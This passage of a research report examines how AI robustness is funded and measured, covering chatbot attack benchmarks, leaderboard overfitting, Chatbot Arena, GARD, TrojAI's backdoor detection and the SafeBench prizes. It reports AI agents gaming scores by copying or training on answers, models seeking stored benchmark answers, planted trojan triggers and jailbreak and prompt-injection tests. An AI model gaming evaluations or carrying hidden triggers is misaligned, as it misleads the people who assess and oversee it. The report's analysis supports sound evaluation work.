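A successful attack on an image classifier produces a wrong label, while one on a chatbot might produce a "harmful" answer, which has no formal definition. Chatbot attacks also have no natural equivalent of changing each pixel value by at most 8, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the request. Attackers may use role-play, long conversations or strings of nonsense, and under some threat models they can retrain the model. It is also unclear which successes should count, since someone who asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence and gets it back has discovered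 nothing new.

The automatic search behind AutoAttack also works less well on language models. An attacker can change a pixel value slightly and follow the gradient, but words can't be adjusted in small steps. People often find the best attacks on language models, so a standard suite of programs would probably miss many weaknesses.

Scoring is also difficult. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but that judge makes mistakes and attackers can fool it too. A defence that filters answers with a similar model can score almost perfectly by blocking the answers the judge would mark as harmful, even though it lets through harmful answers the judge misses. Companies also update their models without notice, so two teams may be testing different systems under the same name.

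Some researchers reply that the field is finally working on real dangers and that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may resist typical attacks better, but see little improvement in the worst case. Gray Swan's late 2025 contest fits this description. Attacks on the most resistant model rarely succeeded, but attackers still broke it in about a third of the settings.

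Rando and colleagues recommend separating demonstrations of dangerous attacks on real products from research meant to advance understanding. The demonstrations are useful even if nobody can measure the danger exactly, but the research should use narrower problems with exact rules. Such a problem might let attackers add only a fixed number of words before a request. A sponsor could combine this limit with an openly available model and a list of forbidden outputs that a program can recognise. No real attacker would keep to the limit, so Gilmer's objection would apply here too, but the sponsor could tell whether defences were improving.

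## What repeated testing does to a leaderboard

RobustBench's test images are public, so researchers can test hundreds of versions of a new defence on them and publish only the one that scores best. Tuning a defence to particular test images in this way is called overfitting to the test set. Recht and colleagues looked for this kind of overfitting on ImageNet.

### Baidu's 200 submissions

The organisers of ImageNet's annual contest kept the test answers secret and let each team submit at most twice a week. In May 2015 ImageNet (2015) announced that one group had evaded the limit by opening several accounts. According to ImageNet's follow-up notice, the group, a team from the Chinese search company Baidu, used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015, including more than 40 in five days. The limit would have allowed about 48 over the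 whole period.

Baidu's team had claimed an error rate of 4.58%, while its two closest rivals had 4.8% and 4.94%, according to the BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test*. The organisers objected that extra submissions let a team pick the luckiest of many similar models and use the test to choose research directions. They called the first advantage small but potentially significant, and asked Baidu to stay out of the contest for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake. Baidu held an inquiry and dismissed the team's leader, who told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules.

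### How much luck can add

Suppose k entries all have the same true accuracy p, and their errors are independent of one another. On a test with n items, the best score will on average exceed p by no more than about:

Lucky gain = √(2 × p × (1 − p) × ln k / n)

This comes to 4.1 percentage points with 200 entries, a true accuracy of 80% and 1,000 test items. The average gain is 3.5 points, and in about one contest in seven the best entry would look at least 4 points better than it is. The table gives average gains, in points, for entries that are all 80% accurate.

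| Entries | 1,000 test items | 10,000 test items | 100,000 test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Adding test items reduces the gain from repeated testing much more than limiting the number of entries does. Going from 200 entries to 10,000 raises the gain by only 40%, while using ten times as many test items cuts it by about two thirds.

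Among 200 independent entries from models as accurate as Baidu's, the best would gain about 0.2 points by luck on a test of 100,000 images, which is nearly all of Baidu's lead. But the team tested many similar models, so it probably gained less than that by luck.

A team can do far more damage if it uses each score to build the next entry. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on a contest with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits sets of random guesses, keeps those that scored above 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote among them. Each of these matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers, 200 random submissions would bring the final entry to about 55%, and 1,000 would bring it to about 61%. It would still score 50% on new questions, since the attacker has learned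 nothing about the task.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, tells entrants less about their scores. It shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. For example, if the margin is one point and the team's best score is 80, the leaderboard will still show 80 if the next entry scores 80.7, but will show 82 if it scores 82.3.

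This works because a team can climb only about 100 one-point steps, however many entries it submits. The team learns only when it climbed and how far, which leaves little information to exploit. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack can inflate a score in proportion to √(k/n). Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows no faster than the cube root of ln(kn)/n, so a team would need an enormous number of entries to distort the leaderboard much. They also prove that no method's error can grow more slowly than √(ln k/n), the rate at which error from luck alone grows.

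A second version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the old best. An entry no better than the old best would still beat it by this margin about 15% of the time by luck, so a new score on the Ladder is evidence of real improvement but not proof.

Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and only a few places in the top ten changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result shows only that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already reliable. The Ladder assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds. If a team had 30 accounts, as Baidu's did, organisers might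 need 30 times as much test data.

### What happened on Kaggle

Kaggle runs its contests in a way that lets overfitting be measured directly. It splits each test into a public part, which supplies the scores entrants see during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. If entrants overfit to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared public and private scores across 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They found less overfitting than they expected. In the busiest contest scored by accuracy, with 35,247 submissions, the two scores were almost identical. Even among the top tenth of entries, the largest gap in the four busiest accuracy contests was about one point.

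Of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, five had clearly inflated public scores on average, and all five had unusual tests. One had 90 public test items, and two others had only 100 and 209 private items. A fourth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. In the fifth, on detecting which surface a robot was moving over, the organisers had not split the data at random, so the private part differed in kind from the public part. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

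They also found more small gaps than chance would produce, so some overfitting probably occurred. Overfitting can matter to an individual entrant even when its average effect is small. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), written by a Kaggle entrant, reports that the entry with the best public score, 0.856, had one of the worst private scores, 0.832. The best private score, 0.860, went to an entry in the middle of the public list.

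The effect was much smaller than the theory allows, probably for several reasons. Few people submit random guesses and combine them by voting. Most try an idea, keep it if the score clearly improves, and otherwise drop it. Blum and Hardt point out that the Ladder enforces roughly this practice.

Many teams also use the same software and get the same items wrong, so 200 entries are far from 200 independent draws. In the example with 1,000 test items, suppose that for any two entries, one is right and the other wrong on only 4% of the items. The average lucky gain then falls from 3.5 points to about 1.2.

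A third explanation is that good methods are simple to describe. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents search for good models using repeated feedback from a validation set (test data used during development). Another agent then summarised the winning method in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), and a fresh agent rebuilt the model from that summary and the training data. Across eight datasets, the rebuilt models largely matched the originals. A summary that short can't carry many quirks of the validation set, so most of the improvement must have been real.

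Roelofs and colleagues go a little beyond their evidence when they conclude that limits on reusing a test may not make results more reliable. They found that overfitting was mild on Kaggle, but Kaggle already had protections against it. It limits how often entrants can submit, and entrants knew that a private test would decide the prizes, which gave them a reason not to chase the public score.

Robustness contests also look more like the exceptions than the typical contest. The WILDS slides come from only five hospitals, just as the brain recordings came from only seven people, so teams could overfit to those hospitals however many images each one supplied. Robustness contests also resemble the contest with the non-random split, because their test data deliberately differ from the practice data. A drop from public to private scores could therefore come from overfitting or from the shift,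 which is another reason to provide several practice environments.

### Choosing which score to publish

Baidu's team broke a rule to get more attempts than its rivals. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, the rules allowed something similar. Visitors to the site type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, so that:

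Chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model in private and published a score only for the version they released. Meta tested 27 private versions leading up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 in early 2025. The paper found no private versions from academic laboratories.

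To measure the benefit of repeated testing, researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. A 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes, so these gaps represent small differences in quality, but they can move a model several places.

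Their simulation of larger numbers of versions is less convincing. The paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, which can't both be right. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Arena, the organisation that runs the ranking, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. By its own analysis, testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain disappears as new votes come in. It also said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error.

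The last point is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose among scores benefits from this kind of random variation. The software developer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first response had also ignored companies' ability to choose among hidden scores, which rewards gaming and deprives the public of useful information about the other versions.

Arena is right that fresh votes remove the luck, just as retesting a contest's winner does. In May 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, decided that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, the released model's score would be marked "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. A developer that tests exactly 10 versions avoids the label, although by Arena's figure the best of 10 would still gain about 7 points.

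A company that tests many versions can also find the one that suits Arena's voters best, and fresh votes won't remove that version's lead on Arena, whether or not it is better elsewhere. Data from the site may help as well. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of it. When the researchers added such data to a model's training, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that the related test has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain may not carry over to its own ranking.

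Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to testing perhaps three private versions at a time. The same rules would suit a robustness prize, because a sponsor who sees one result from a team needs to know whether it was the team's only attempt or the best of 27.

### A ranking decided by eleven tasks

Even a contest with a hidden test can produce a ranking that means little. In a 2025 contest based on a benchmark called AssetOpsBench, teams improved AI agents that help to maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. One track covered planning and the other execution. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, report that 149 teams registered and 11 received a final ranking. The organisers calculated the scores as follows:

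Track score = 0.6 × public score + 0.3 × hidden score + 0.1 × text-match score

Final score = 0.4 × planning score + 0.6 × execution score

In the execution track, the correlation between public and hidden scores was −0.13 across 13 teams. The public leader fell from 72.7% to 45.5%, while two teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%.

Noise is a better explanation for this than severe overfitting. The public and hidden tests each had only 11 tasks, so one task was worth 9 points, and luck alone would commonly move a score by 15 points. Overfitting would have lowered hidden scores in general, yet the average fell by only 1.4 points. In planning, where public and hidden scores did agree fairly well, the average fell by 11.3 points. Overfitting or harder hidden tasks could explain that drop.

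The formula also caused trouble because the public and hidden scores ran from 0 to 100, while the text-match score ran from 0 to 1 and so had almost no effect. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped first and second place, which were 0.23 points apart. Patel and colleagues recalculated the ranking with 80 combinations of weights and scales, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them. The top two teams were too close for the contest to show which was better, though the 44% isn't the probability that the right team won, because some of the combinations are extreme, such as ignoring one track entirely.

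The organisers also gave the public score twice the weight of the hidden score, which rewarded teams most for the tasks they had practised on. They could have based the ranking on hidden tasks alone and used many more of them.

### When AI agents chase the score

Kaggle's reassuring record comes from contests that people entered before 2020. AI agents can now test one small change after another all day, so the number of attempts is much larger.

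Bertran and colleagues found that repeated testing need not cause overfitting. They told their agents to try a range of approaches and use the metric to choose between them. In one experiment, they replaced the scores with a stricter form of the Ladder that revealed only whether each model beat the previous best, and the agents did as well as or better than those that saw full scores. But when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the agents overfitted badly. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. A cash prize creates an incentive closer to the second instruction, so it is important to keep the validation data from entrants.

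*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes research in which a user repeatedly presses an agent to raise its score on a file that includes the answers. The agent's shortcuts were mostly copying the answers or training on them, which raised the public score but not the hidden one. OpenAI (2026) reported that in July 2026 models under evaluation tried to obtain stored benchmark answers.

*AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments with agents that entered past Kaggle contests. Choosing each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of entries that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper attributes this gap to reuse of the validation data and to agents that gamed the scores they reported. The gap somewhat overstates the problem, because choosing by test score also picks entries that were lucky on the test.

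Agents have also changed the work of running a contest. In 2026 OpenAI challenged the public to build the best language model that fitted in 16 megabytes and trained in ten minutes. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, over 1,000 people made more than 2,000 submissions in eight weeks, and the vast majority mentioned using agents. When an entry that broke the rules scored well, other people's agents sometimes copied it and kept developing the same approach. On some days OpenAI received hundreds of submissions, too many for its staff to inspect, so it built an automated checker to flag suspicious ones for human review.

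### Protections and their costs

Hidden data is the basic protection, and its main drawback is that it leaves organisers with less data for everything else. In the photo contest, Kaggle reserved 8,400 of its 12,000 test items for the final ranking and used the other 3,600 for the public one. For a robustness prize, organisers should hide whole environments as well as individual items, so they might need to pay for data from several hospitals that no entrant will see until the contest ends.

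Submission limits are hard to enforce. More than half of the teams in the AssetOpsBench contest registered several usernames, often because each member had one, so organisers can't assume that extra accounts are a sign of cheating. Limits also penalise honest mistakes. About 18% of submissions to that contest failed its technical checks, and each failure used up one of a team's 50 attempts. A sponsor with a large test and a hidden final test can set a generous limit. If the test is small, the Ladder is probably a better choice than a strict limit, though it would give no feedback to teams making real but small improvements.

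Organisers can also require teams to submit code, which the organisers then run, so that entrants never see even the test inputs. This prevents people from labelling the test by hand, but the organisers must pay for the computing and isolate the programs from the answers. They may also need to repeat the training to check that a result is genuine. OpenAI did this for every record-setting entry, which was practical because training took ten minutes on eight processors. Repeating weeks of training would be far more expensive. A sponsor could save money by rebuilding only the finalists' models, perhaps from short descriptions. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, rebuilding from short descriptions exposed every checkpoint where an agent had exploited the validation data, and wrongly flagged 9% of the others.

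Fresh tests give the strongest protection, because nobody can have tuned a model to data that didn't yet exist. They are also expensive, and small differences in data collection can shift every score, as happened with ImageNetV2. Organisers should therefore compare finalists' scores on the new data with each other, not with their old scores. This may take fewer items than a sponsor would expect. If two finalists are one percentage point apart and exactly one of them is right on only 4% of images, about 1,600 new images would make the gap twice its standard error. But if the prize is for accuracy in new hospitals, 1,600 images from one hospital would show only which system is better there.

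## Government research programmes and grants for robustness

Governments have also paid researchers in advance to study robustness, though programmes differ in how much they test the work. Two US programmes, GARD and TrojAI, contracted teams and tested their work repeatedly. Researchers funded by grants from the US National Science Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute do most of the measurement themselves.

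### GARD

DARPA, which also ran the desert races and cyber contests, invited proposals for a programme on adversarial attacks in February 2019. *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) describes a 48-month programme with a planned start that December. DARPA wanted a theory of why models can be fooled, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and realistic tests of those defences. The programme covered images, sound and video, and each of its three phases was to include at least one test in the physical world. It excluded general robustness to noise, so it dealt with deliberate attacks, not accidental distribution shift.

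Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one part of the programme, which Intel described as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. The Pentagon requested $10 million for the whole programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025 because the work was ending, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

DARPA didn't let any organisation build both defences and the testbed, and a separate government evaluator designed the test scenarios. It also set numerical targets in advance, using four accuracies:

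- N is the accuracy of an undefended system that nobody is attacking.
- P is the accuracy of the same system under attack.
- B is the accuracy under attack with an existing defence.
- M is the accuracy under attack with the new defence.

The two main metrics were:

Recovery = (M − P) / (N − P)

Improvement over the existing defence = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose an attack lowers accuracy from 90% to 10%, an existing defence brings it back to 50%, and a new one brings it back to 70%. The new defence has a recovery of 0.75 and an improvement of 1.5. Defences had to exceed these targets:

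| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery, all types of data | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Improvement, images | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| Improvement, sound and video | 1.3 | 10 | 100 |

The improvement targets are a poor measure of success because they can be met only if the existing defence is weak. In the example, even a perfect defence, which restores accuracy to 90%, has an improvement of only 2. An improvement of 3 is possible only if the existing defence recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy, and an improvement of 100 only if it recovers less than 1%. DARPA suggested adversarial training as the existing defence. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists an accuracy of 94.8% for an ordinary classifier, 0% for the same classifier under attack and 44.0% for early adversarial training under attack. With those figures, a perfect defence would reach an improvement of only 2.15. GARD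 used larger images, on which the existing defence may have been weaker and the maximum improvement therefore higher.

The recovery target was possible but very ambitious. On CIFAR-10 it would mean about 90% accuracy under attack, roughly what people achieve on the altered images. The best model on RobustBench, from 2024, has a recovery of 0.78.

DARPA did anticipate some gaming. It warned that another measure, N − M, could look good if the tester used a weak attack, since accuracy would then hardly fall whatever the defence did. But it relied only on published attacks and told teams not to develop new ones. The testbed's builders could adapt published attacks to a scenario, which is less demanding than tailoring an attack to each defence. Tramèr and colleagues later broke 13 defences by tailoring known techniques to each one, so high scores in GARD's tests would not have been conclusive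 evidence of robustness.

The best-documented results are shared tools. DARPA's *GARD* lists four:

- Armory is a testbed for running repeatable tests of defences.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library of attacks, defences and tests.
- APRICOT is a dataset for studying printed patches that fool object detectors in the real world.
- A set of training materials from Google contains simple examples of common kinds of defence.

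GARD deserves only part of the credit for the toolbox. DARPA (2021) acknowledged that researchers first developed it outside the programme and that GARD then paid to extend it.

In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's central AI office. Turek gave no figures, and DARPA's page on the programme doesn't report recovery or improvement scores, so these accounts don't show whether any team met the 2019 targets. According to a 2025 DARPA notice for a later programme, reposted as governmentcontracts.us' *Future Program*, researchers still typically test attacks under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield.

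### TrojAI

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020. A trojan is a flaw that someone plants in a model to make it misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might read stop signs correctly except when they carry a yellow sticky note. Ordinary accuracy tests miss the flaw because their images don't contain the trigger. TrojAI mostly measured how well software could tell flawed models from clean ones, rather than how robust the models were.

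The programme combined contracts with a competition. Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, SRI International and Peraton led the final contracted teams. NIST and three research laboratories built the tests and judged the results. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 models, about half of them flawed, in 27 datasets.

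For most rounds NIST divided the models into three groups. It published one for teams to learn from and kept the other two secret, one for the leaderboard and one to check for overfitting. NIST ran the teams' programs on machines cut off from the internet, and each team could submit roughly every 12 hours. Outside teams could also register and enter. IARPA says that after each round the evaluators studied the conditions in which the detectors worked.

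Rounds became harder in two ways. They moved from image classifiers to language tasks, object detectors, agents that learn by trial and error, and finally large language models. Over time, NIST also tended to release fewer models to learn from. For example, it released 1,000 in June 2020 but only 12 for the language model round of April 2024.

IARPA changed the main metric partway through. A detector gave each model a probability of being flawed, and NIST at first scored it by cross-entropy:

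Penalty = −ln(probability the detector gave to the correct answer)

A detector that always outputs 50% has a penalty of 0.69. If a detector gives the correct answer for a model a probability of 10%, its penalty on that model is 2.3, and at 1% the penalty is 4.6. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values, which improved their scores without making their detectors better at telling models apart.

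NIST therefore switched to AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen flawed model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUC doesn't show whether the probabilities are right, so a buyer deciding whether to accept a single model still needs to choose a cut-off.

Reese and colleagues report results from 17 rounds for the methods they consider arguably the most successful, which search for an input that triggers a model's hidden behaviour. The table shows these methods' highest AUC in each round.

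| Round | Task | Models released | Secret test models | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 |
| August 2020 | Image classification | 1,104 | 144 | 0.91 |
| December 2020 | Image classification | 1,008 | 288 | 0.92 |
| February 2021 | Image classification | 1,007 | 288 | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of text | 1,656 | 504 | 0.95 |
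| April 2021 | Judging the sentiment of text | 48 | 480 | 0.94 |
| May 2021 | Finding names in text | 192 | 384 | 0.92 |
| September 2021 | Answering questions | 120 | 360 | 0.92 |
| January 2022 | Summarising text | 210 | 420 | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 144 | 144 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 288 | 216 | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 121 | 185 | 0.93 |
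| July 2023 | Navigating a simple game | 238 | 238 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Navigating a varied game | 222 | 296 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Detecting malicious phone apps | 120 | 120 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Detecting malicious network traffic | 48 | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |

Scores stayed above 0.9 in most rounds, even though the tasks changed and teams usually had fewer examples. That is a good record, but it isn't evidence that one general detector improved over four years, because teams had to do substantial work to adapt their methods to each new kind of model.

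The perfect score on language models needs the most caution. It was very unlikely to be luck, since a random ordering of six flawed and six clean models has a 1 in 924 chance of being perfect. But 12 models can't represent many kinds of flaw. The evaluators tested the four perfect-scoring detectors on 12 flawed models that NIST had built but left out of the official round. Results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did about as well as guessing. In a similar check on an earlier question-answering round, the typical loss was less than 0.05. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models remain an unsolved security problem, despite the perfect scores on the leaderboard.

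The evaluators also looked for overfitting in the February 2021 round. Detectors often did better on the published models than on the secret ones, but they did no better on the leaderboard's secret models than on those NIST had kept in reserve. Repeated submissions had therefore caused little overfitting, as on Kaggle. Specialising a detector to one type of round was a bigger problem. When the evaluators tested detectors from three image rounds on models from the other rounds, many did well only in their own round, although one team's later entries transferred better than its earlier ones.

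In the programme's last year, IARPA also tested methods for removing flaws. NIST scored them by what it called fidelity:

Fidelity = share of the attack's success removed × share of ordinary accuracy kept

On image classifiers, SRI's best method scored 0.94 or 0.97 (the final report gives both figures), while simply pruning parts of the network scored 0.52. For language models, a general knowledge exam replaced ordinary accuracy. The top entry scored 0.52, and the planted flaws still worked about 66% of the time.

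Even that 0.52 overstates performance, because NIST included clean models and set the first factor to 1 for them. A program that changed nothing would score 1 on every clean model and 0 on every flawed one. The published averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so such a program would average about 0.43. NIST could have avoided this by reporting the flawed models separately. Reese and colleagues openly report the weak result and list complete removal as an unsolved problem.

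TrojAI also produced findings outside its targets. Clean models sometimes behaved as if they had trojans because they had learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. These shortcuts caused false alarms, but they also suggested that trojan detectors might find weaknesses to distribution shift. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which supports funding more than one approach.

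Reese, who managed the programme, claimed a "massive scientific impact" in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*. The evidence offered was more than 150 publications and the use of TrojAI's data by outside researchers, including a group at the Alan Turing Institute. Use by researchers IARPA wasn't paying is better evidence than the publication count, since contracted teams would be expected to publish. The final report is less positive about the open leaderboard and says the programme engaged outside researchers less than it had hoped.

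### Grants without a common score

In 2023 the National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Its private partners were the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) and the foundation Good Ventures.

Applicants had to define safety precisely for their whole system and explain how they would provide rigorous evidence of it, through mathematical proof or analysis backed by experiments. The call for proposals said that accuracy on a fixed test set gives only limited assurance about how a system will behave in unfamiliar conditions. It also ruled out projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better general performance. That rule avoids the problem with paying for accuracy on ImageNetV2, which can reward general improvement rather than robustness.

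The foundation announced the first $10.9 million in awards in October 2023, many of them for work on robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Each team defined safety for its own system, so the programme has no common score. One project might prove that a drone stays within a safe area, while another tests whether a language model obeys a constraint, and the two results can't be sensibly averaged.

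The UK AI Security Institute, which sponsored Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, has also funded broader research. In October 2024 it opened its Systemic Safety Grants, with £4 million in the first round for research on how society can withstand failures and misuse of AI. In 2025 it added a £5 million Challenge Fund for research on problems such as safeguards and the control of AI systems. Both offered up to £200,000 per project.

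The institute's largest scheme is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. The institute and its partners launched it in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to £27 million, and the first grants had gone to 60 projects in eight countries. Some of this research could make models more robust, for instance by helping them resist attempts to bypass their safeguards. But none of the three schemes pays researchers according to a robustness metric or sets a score for the projects to reach collectively.

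The programmes differ a lot in how much of what they planned to measure they later reported:

| Programme | What it set out to measure | What it has reported |
|---|---|---|
| GARD | Accuracy recovered under attack, with targets for each phase | Shared tools and a general claim of better defences, without scores against the targets |
| TrojAI | How well detectors identify flawed models | Scores by round, a change of metric, checks for overfitting and failures on other models |
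| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | A safety property chosen by each project | Awards and individual research results, with no common score |
| UK institute's grants | No common metric | Awards and individual research results, with no common score |

TrojAI's results are much easier to judge than GARD's, even though GARD had the most precise targets. A numerical target is of little use to the public unless the sponsor also commits to publishing the result.

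### Did the funding cause the progress?

Even good records of progress don't show what a programme caused, because nobody knows what the same researchers would have done without the money. Companies and other funders were also working on the same problems.

GARD's contribution to progress on RobustBench is hard to isolate. Between 2019 and 2023, roughly the period of GARD, the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 59.5% to 71.1%. Much of that gain came from larger networks and better synthetic images, and many teams contributed to it. Turek said that GARD had developed some of its algorithms with researchers at Google, so even for a single method it may be impossible to separate the effect of public funding from that of a company's own work.

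TrojAI's scores hardly rose in the first two years, but the tests kept changing, so flat scores could hide real progress. The programme also depended on industry for what it could study, and could begin work on large language models only after Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023.

A sponsor can separate some of these effects by keeping old systems and running them on every new test, to see whether newer methods do better on the same models. TrojAI's evaluators did this for three image rounds. An open leaderboard can also help, since entrants without contracts show roughly what the field achieves without the sponsor's money. The comparison is imperfect because sponsors tend to choose strong teams, and TrojAI attracted fewer outside entrants than its organisers wanted.

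A grant-maker with many applicants could choose by lottery among proposals that reviewers rate about equally, then compare the winners with the losers a few years later. This would suit a scheme with 60 awards better than a programme with four contracted teams. The comparison would still need an outcome that all the projects could affect, such as publications or use of their methods by others, so the problem of finding a common measure would remain.

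### When to pay before the results

The argument for grants is strongest where nobody yet knows what to measure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* recommends matching the type of funding to a technology's maturity, with quick grants for basic research and commitments to buy the finished product where researchers can define clear technical milestones. It predicts that companies will fix failures that drive away customers but spend too little on research with no immediate commercial use.

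TrojAI supports this advice. IARPA replaced a metric that rewarded the wrong skill, and later added a goal of removing flaws. In a prize competition, either change could have altered who won and given entrants grounds to complain. Contracted teams could adapt because their income didn't depend on the old rules.

Advance payment also gives researchers time to recover from a poor start. In three image rounds from August 2020 to February 2021, a team from Indiana University scored AUCs of 0.71, 0.65 and 0.61, not far above guessing. In the next round, on text, it scored 0.95, slightly ahead of the 0.94 from Purdue University's team, the only other team listed. A university group that depended on prizes might have given up after the third image round.

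The same example shows the drawback, since IARPA also paid for the results of 0.61. Most grants for risky research produce nothing remarkable. The federation's memo praises an earlier National Science Foundation scheme for small, fast grants because more than 10% of its projects led to transformative results. If that figure is right, up to nine in ten did not. That can still be a good return when the grants are small, but a sponsor that wants a particular score raised by a particular date has little assurance of getting it.

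DARPA reserved the right to fund GARD projects in stages, with options to continue. This limits a sponsor's losses only if it is willing to stop funding a project. DARPA wrote in GARD's call for proposals that it would weigh any missed target against other considerations, such as computing costs. This flexibility is reasonable for research, but it makes almost any result defensible afterwards. A sponsor could keep the flexibility and still require each team to publish its score against the original target before receiving money for the next stage.

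## Prizes for new tests instead of higher scores

A sponsor without a good metric can fund research through grants, or it can hold a competition in which researchers submit new tests and a panel awards prizes to the best. Private funders have paid for two such competitions, SafeBench and the Inverse Scaling Prize. A government that followed Whittlestone and Clark's plan could start with a similar competition.

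### SafeBench

The Center for AI Safety, a US research nonprofit, ran SafeBench from March 2024 to February 2025 with $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, it attracted nearly 100 entries in four categories:

- Robustness meant reliability against attackers and in highly unusual situations.
- Monitoring included detecting malicious use and unexpected behaviour.
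- Alignment meant building models that pursue human values that are hard to specify.
- Safety applications used machine learning to reduce wider risks.

Four judges considered how clearly each test assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy the results were to evaluate. *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, a list of open contests, gives three more criteria: fine-grained scores, appropriate difficulty and working code. The contest awarded three first prizes and five second prizes, as the Center for AI Safety's *Work overview* confirms.

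| Winning test | Prize | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Whether models can solve 40 professional-level hacking exercises |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether AI agents can do their work and resist prompt injections |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | How easily attackers can plant hidden triggers in language models |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Whether agents can exploit 40 critical flaws in real web applications |
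| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether 28,000 attempts to bypass safeguards work on models that accept images |
| Poser | $20,000 | Whether inspecting models' internals reveals which ones misbehave when unlikely to be caught |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | Whether models can recognise their own text, predict their own behaviour and tell tests from real use |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Whether models can find and correct mistakes in biology laboratory protocols |

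Robustness drew the most entries, according to the Center for AI Safety, and three of the winners measure it. AgentDojo has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security cases. It scores both task completion and security, so an agent can't do well by refusing every task. BackdoorLLM tests eight attacks on six types of model, using the kind of planted flaw that TrojAI studied. JailBreakV combines 20,000 text prompts with 8,000 image inputs to test whether jailbreaks that work on text-only models also work on models that accept images.

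All three concern deliberate attacks. None of the eight winners measures how well a system performs under an accidental distribution shift, such as a move to a new hospital, although the robustness category was broad enough to include such a test.

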